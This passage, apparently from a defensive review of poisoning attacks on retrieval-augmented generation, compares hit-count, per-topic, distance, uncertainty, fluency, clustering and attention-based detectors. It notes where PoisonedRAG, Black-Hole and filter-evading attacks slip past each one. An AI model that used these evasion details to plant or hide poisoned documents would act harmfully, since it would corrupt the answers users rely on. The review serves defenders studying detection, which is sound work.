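| 25% | 1.1% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 7% | Below 0.1% | 35.5% | 34.2% |

The comparison came out the same way on all five embedding models. For hubs made of text, the per-topic score did slightly worse, catching an average of 85% compared with 91%. The paper's main results show no gain from per-topic scoring at any setting, but a later table lists a gain of 6.5 percentage points in one of five runs and 2.5 in another. The average gain of 1.8 points could easily be chance.

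Much of the disagreement comes from how each group defined success. Habler and colleagues used a ranking with a fixed number of places, while Pathak and Sharma used a fixed threshold. An invented collection of 5,000 documents, with 5% of questions about pensions, shows the difference.

| Documents | Number | Share of all questions | Share of pensions questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless hubs | 15 | 10% | 10% |
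| Hubs planted for pensions | 10 | 3% | 60% |
| Average document | – | 0.4% | 0.4% |

If reviewers can inspect only 10 documents, all 10 will be harmless hubs. An alarm at 2% uses the same overall count and flags all 25 hubs, including the 10 planted ones, but the defender inspects more documents. If the defender counts only pensions questions, the planted hubs move to the top of the list.

Habler and colleagues' figures support this explanation. They report an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.995 for the overall scan that found nothing. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen planted document scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. On average, then, only 0.5% of the honest documents scored higher than a planted hub. If the collection had about 5,000 items, like the others in the paper, that is about 25 documents. Reviewers would probably have found most of the planted hubs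 by inspecting 35 documents instead of 10.

Pathak and Sharma's threshold, by contrast, flagged about 1,000 documents in a corpus of 100,000. At the main setting, their planted hubs also scored far above it, so per-topic scoring could hardly improve on the result. When they ran Cisco's detector on the same corpus, both its overall and its topic-based versions found every hub, so, as they acknowledge, the topic-based version could not show an advantage.

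Their per-topic score also had little data. Dividing 5,571 test questions among 500 topics leaves about 11 per topic, so even a document retrieved for every question on its topic gets only about 11 hits. With so few questions, a few hits are enough to make an unpoisoned document look unusual. With the embedding model MiniLM, the score flagged 33% of ordinary definitions and overviews.

### Why a topic-specific hub is often visible everywhere

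Pathak and Sharma explain their result by the similarity between the embeddings of questions on different topics. In their main model, the average cosine between the centre of one topic's questions and the centre of all questions was 0.86. A document close to the pensions questions is therefore also fairly close to questions about everything else, and those questions retrieve it even if the attacker doesn't want them to. A computer search for an embedding that attracts one topic and stays unnoticed overall did not find one.

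The explanation is plausible, but the comparison of models supports it only weakly. If it described the only factor involved, the overall count should work best where the topics are closest together. But the cosine was highest (0.96) in e5-large-v2, the only model on which the check missed many topic-specific hubs, and lowest (0.47) in MiniLM, where the check caught all of them.

A hub planted in an isolated subject, such as TREC-COVID's, can escape both the per-topic score and the overall count. Pathak and Sharma give no figures, but the small number of questions probably matters. Only about half of the collection's 50 questions became test questions. A hub that appears for a fifth of the questions on the subject would average five hits from 25 test questions, but almost a quarter of the time it would by chance get fewer than four, which is too few for an alarm.

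The per-topic score did worse than the overall count in this case. Legitimate documents that matched these few questions already had concentrated hits, so a planted one stood out less. More questions on the subject would probably help more than a different formula. Cisco's result still gives a company with few reviewers a good reason to count hits on sensitive subjects such as pensions separately, with a few hundred questions for each.

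### Documents for one question

PoisonedRAG, the attack by Zou and colleagues, doesn't need a hub. Each planted text has one part that gets it retrieved for a known question and another that leads the model to the false answer. Suppose a defender runs 10,000 test questions against a corpus of about 2.7 million texts and retrieves five results for each, which gives 50,000 hits. A planted text might get one hit if its question is in the test set, or a few if the set also has similar questions. Thousands of clean texts would have the same count. If its question isn't in the test set, the planted text will probably get no hits.

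The retrieval count therefore gives no warning. This is inferred from the attack's design rather than measured, but there is little reason to doubt it. Pathak and Sharma exclude single-question attacks from those their check should catch.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested PoisonedRAG along with 12 other attacks and seven defences. Without access to the retriever, PoisonedRAG succeeded for 62–91% of questions on five standard datasets, compared with 97% in the original experiment. The paper also reports that defences that detect poisoned texts had a negligible effect on most attacks.

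Adding more texts with the correct answers to each dataset helped much more, Zhang, Xin and colleagues found. On MS MARCO, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 81% to 30% with a medium expansion and to 8% with a large one, because the extra texts pushed the planted ones out of the results. One version of another attack, CorruptRAG, still succeeded 44% of the time after the large expansion. A company can't write dozens of pages about every question, but it could have several good documents covering the few where a false answer would do serious damage.

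### Distance from trusted documents

A company can also compare a document with ones it already trusts. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) developed such a check after studying attacks on medical search. The poisoned documents combined a medical question with unrelated material, such as invented personal data. Across 225 combinations of corpus, retriever, question set and added material, the planted document ranked in the top two results for its question 58–100% of the time. The paper calls this a universal attack because almost any material can be added, but each document targets one question.

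These documents rank highly because their embeddings are close to the question's, while those of honest documents usually aren't. With Contriever, the embeddings of questions and their best honest matches were about 70 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.34). A document that contains the question is much closer, which makes it rank first and also makes it look unusual among honest documents.

The check starts with an anchor set of clean documents on the questions that the defender wants to protect. It then calculates how far a new document's embedding x is from the anchors, with a measure called the Mahalanobis distance:

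s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here, μ is the average anchor embedding, and Σ describes how much the anchors vary in each direction. If the directions are independent, the formula divides each squared deviation by the variance in that direction and adds the results. For example, suppose the anchors have a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another. A document that differs from the average by 2 in the first direction scores 4/4 = 1, while one that differs by 2 in the second scores 4/0.25 = 16, because the anchors hardly vary there. Ordinary distance would treat the two documents as equally unusual.

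With hundreds of dimensions and a limited number of anchors, some directions will appear to have almost no variance, and dividing by such small variances would produce enormous scores. Xian and colleagues therefore mix each variance with the average over all directions. With a 20% weight on the average, the variances in the example become 3.6 and 0.6, and the scores become 1.1 and 6.4.

The check raises an alarm when a document scores above the 95th percentile of the anchors' own scores. It detected nearly all the poisoned documents in almost every test, and it filtered more than 95% of PoisonedRAG's texts. This is the best published result here for documents aimed at one question. However, about 5% of honest documents like the anchors would also trigger the alarm. For a company that adds 500 chunks a day, that is about 25 false alarms, compared with five from a hit-count threshold set to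 flag 1%.

A clean page on a new subject would also be far from the anchors, and an FAQ page might be too, because it contains questions. Defenders need clean documents for every subject they want to protect, so the check suits a few sensitive subjects better than a whole company wiki. The check might also catch topic-specific hubs, but Xian and colleagues didn't test those.

### Watching how the model reacts

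In *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, Levi (2026) looked for traces that poisoned documents leave in the language model. For each of 100 HotpotQA questions, the model summarised up to ten sets of five honest documents. Levi then replaced one to three documents in a set with PoisonedRAG texts and had the model summarise the set again.

For each summary, Levi recorded the activations in the model's last layer (the internal numbers it computes while writing), the embedding of the summary, and a score for the model's uncertainty about its own words. A standard outlier test then compared these measurements with those for the honest sets. At least one measurement revealed the planted texts in 2,010 of 2,496 cases, and the other 486 (19.5%) went undetected.

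The uncertainty score alone caught all 2,010, so activations and embeddings added no detections. This is useful to defenders, who can't access the activations of many commercial models. The summaries worked as well as answers to the targeted question, so defenders don't need to know which question the attacker chose.

The 80% detection rate is hard to interpret because Levi didn't measure false alarms, and a test that flagged every set would have caught 100%. Honest documents that contradict each other would probably make the model less certain too, for example when an old expenses policy is still in the index. The method needs several honest sets for comparison and a new summary for every check, so running it on each question takes a lot of computation. It could be more useful as a second check on documents that already look suspicious.

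### Does the text read normally?

A fluency filter looks only at the text. It usually measures perplexity, or how unexpected a language model finds each word after the words before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

n is the number of words, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to word i. The perplexity is 10 if every word has a probability of 1 in 10, and 10,000 if every word has a probability of 1 in 10,000. A string of unconnected words has a much higher perplexity than normal prose.

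Such a filter would probably flag the garbled hubs made by Pathak and Sharma and by Zhong and colleagues, so it might catch some topic-specific hubs that a hit count misses. But a language model can write PoisonedRAG's false passages, and these read like any other text. Li and colleagues didn't test a filter themselves, but they cite one attack, CPA-RAG, whose texts reliably passed such filters.

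Legitimate files can also score badly, since a parts list, a price table or a poor scan may look less like prose than a well-written lie. A fluency filter takes little compute and may be worth running, but passing it is very weak evidence that a document is safe.

### When planted documents are no longer rare

The hit count also becomes less reliable as planted hubs make up a larger share of a collection. The table gives Habler and colleagues' results for five collections in more detail, with a calculated limit in the second column.

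| Planted share | Highest possible average count of planted documents | Average AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 times the overall average | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 20 times | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 10 times | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 20% | 5 times | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 3.3 times | 0.82 | 0.62 |

The signal weakens as planted documents make up more of the collection, because the results have a fixed number of places. If planted documents make up 2% of the collection and take every place, their mean hit count is 50 times that of the whole collection. At 30%, it can be at most 3.3 times as high, and many natural hubs get more hits than that. Planted documents also displace each other, so some may get no hits.

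Habler and colleagues attribute the decline to the planted documents shifting the baseline. This can't fully explain the lower AUC, because changing the median or the MAD doesn't change the documents' ranking. The hit counts of poisoned and clean documents must overlap. A shifted baseline would also make a fixed alarm threshold less reliable, since the same count would give a different score.

On MS-COCO, the AUC stayed at 1.00 even when 30% of the documents were planted, but in the collection of computer code it fell to 0.76 at 10%. The paper considers attacks of 10–30% unlikely, which is reasonable for a corpus of a million documents, where 10% means 100,000 additions. In a project folder with 200 files, 10% is about 20 files, which one person could upload in an afternoon. In an index that small, a hit count needs support from upload records.

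A small planted share doesn't guarantee detection either. In the Black-Hole Attack, the planted vectors made up only 1% of the corpus, and the hit-count filter missed many of those placed with public questions. Even in a collection of 138 million documents, vectors placed this way took 81.5% of the top-ten places.

### Clustering the results

SeCon-RAG and TrustRAG, the defences that group similar embeddings, also struggled with this attack. TrustRAG removes the denser group of results on the assumption that planted texts resemble each other, which fits PoisonedRAG because it planted five texts for each question. A single planted text wouldn't form a dense group, so TrustRAG might instead remove several honest versions of the same policy.

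TrustRAG flagged many planted vectors in Li and colleagues' attack, but few genuine results were left to keep. When the attacker used public questions on HotpotQA, an average of about four planted results and fewer than one genuine result would remain after filtering, so the model would still receive mostly planted text.

Li and colleagues measured the damage to answers in LongRAG with the F1 score, which compares the words of an answer with those of the correct one. The score fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue, a set of harder questions that require several facts.

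They mention one defence that removes these vectors completely, recomputing all the embeddings with a new model, but consider it too expensive to do often. That seems too pessimistic for a small company. At the 26.4 milliseconds per chunk that Pathak and Sharma measured on a laptop, 100,000 chunks would take about 44 minutes. Rebuilding the search index without recomputing the embeddings doesn't help, because the planted vectors remain.

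The same problem arises with ordinary text if someone splits material across many documents that are each unremarkable. Habler and colleagues list low-volume attacks as a limitation of their detector, so a defender would have to rely on totals for each uploader and source.

### Does an influential document have to look different?

*Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that a few poisoned passages can control an answer only if they outweigh the clean ones. To do that, they need an unusually strong influence on the model, which should always leave a trace that distinguishes them from the rest.

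The filter measures attention, the weight that a language model gives to each part of its input while it writes. It adds up the attention that each retrieved passage receives and converts it to a percentage of the total. Ten passages of equal influence would get 10% each. A poisoned passage usually gets much more, especially for the words of the false answer. The filter calculates the variance of the ten percentages and, if it exceeds 26.2, removes the passage with the most attention. If the other nine passages share the remaining attention equally, this happens when one passage gets more than about 25%.

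One test of whether attention reveals poisoning compared two sets of results for the same question, one clean and one with a poisoned passage. Picking the set with the higher variance in attention identified the poisoned one 83% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate ranged from 48% to 99%, depending on the model, the attack and the questions. A live system has a harder task because it has only one set of results.

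The filter nevertheless worked well when one of the ten passages was poisoned. Without it, the most successful attack, which hid instructions in passages read by Llama 2, worked 88.2% of the time. The filter reduced this to 5% or less. Averaged over models and attacks, 5–10% of attacks still succeeded with the filter, depending on the dataset. When there was no attack, the filter lowered accuracy by five or six percentage points.

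Choudhary and colleagues then built attacks designed to avoid the filter. These succeeded on 22% of questions on average and 35% at most, though each test covered only 20 questions. The attacker had to know the question, the model and the honest passages, and the computation took up to five hours per question. Those requirements would deter many attackers, but the successful attacks show that a poisoned passage can influence an answer while leaving a much weaker trace. The argument gives reason to expect a trace but doesn't prove that it must be large enough to detect.

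Choudhary and colleagues put the poisoned passages straight into the results, so they never measured how often a retriever would return them for other questions. A document aimed at one question can have a huge influence on that answer and still have an ordinary retrieval count.

The argument assumes that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are poisoned. Li and colleagues' attack often violates this assumption, which makes the clean passages the exceptions. The argument also assumes that most clean passages are relevant to the question. When an employee asks about late taxis, perhaps one chunk contains the rule and the others only mention travel. The model should attend most to the chunk with the rule, but the filter might remove it. The filter may also miss a planted document that pushes better ones out of the results, because such a document doesn't have to influence the model at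 all.

The signal misses a one-line change to the real expenses policy, which wouldn't show up in the small log at the beginning. The policy is supposed to determine the answer, so strong attention to it is normal. The edited text reads well, and its embedding hardly changes. Comparing the file with its previous version would show the changed line immediately.
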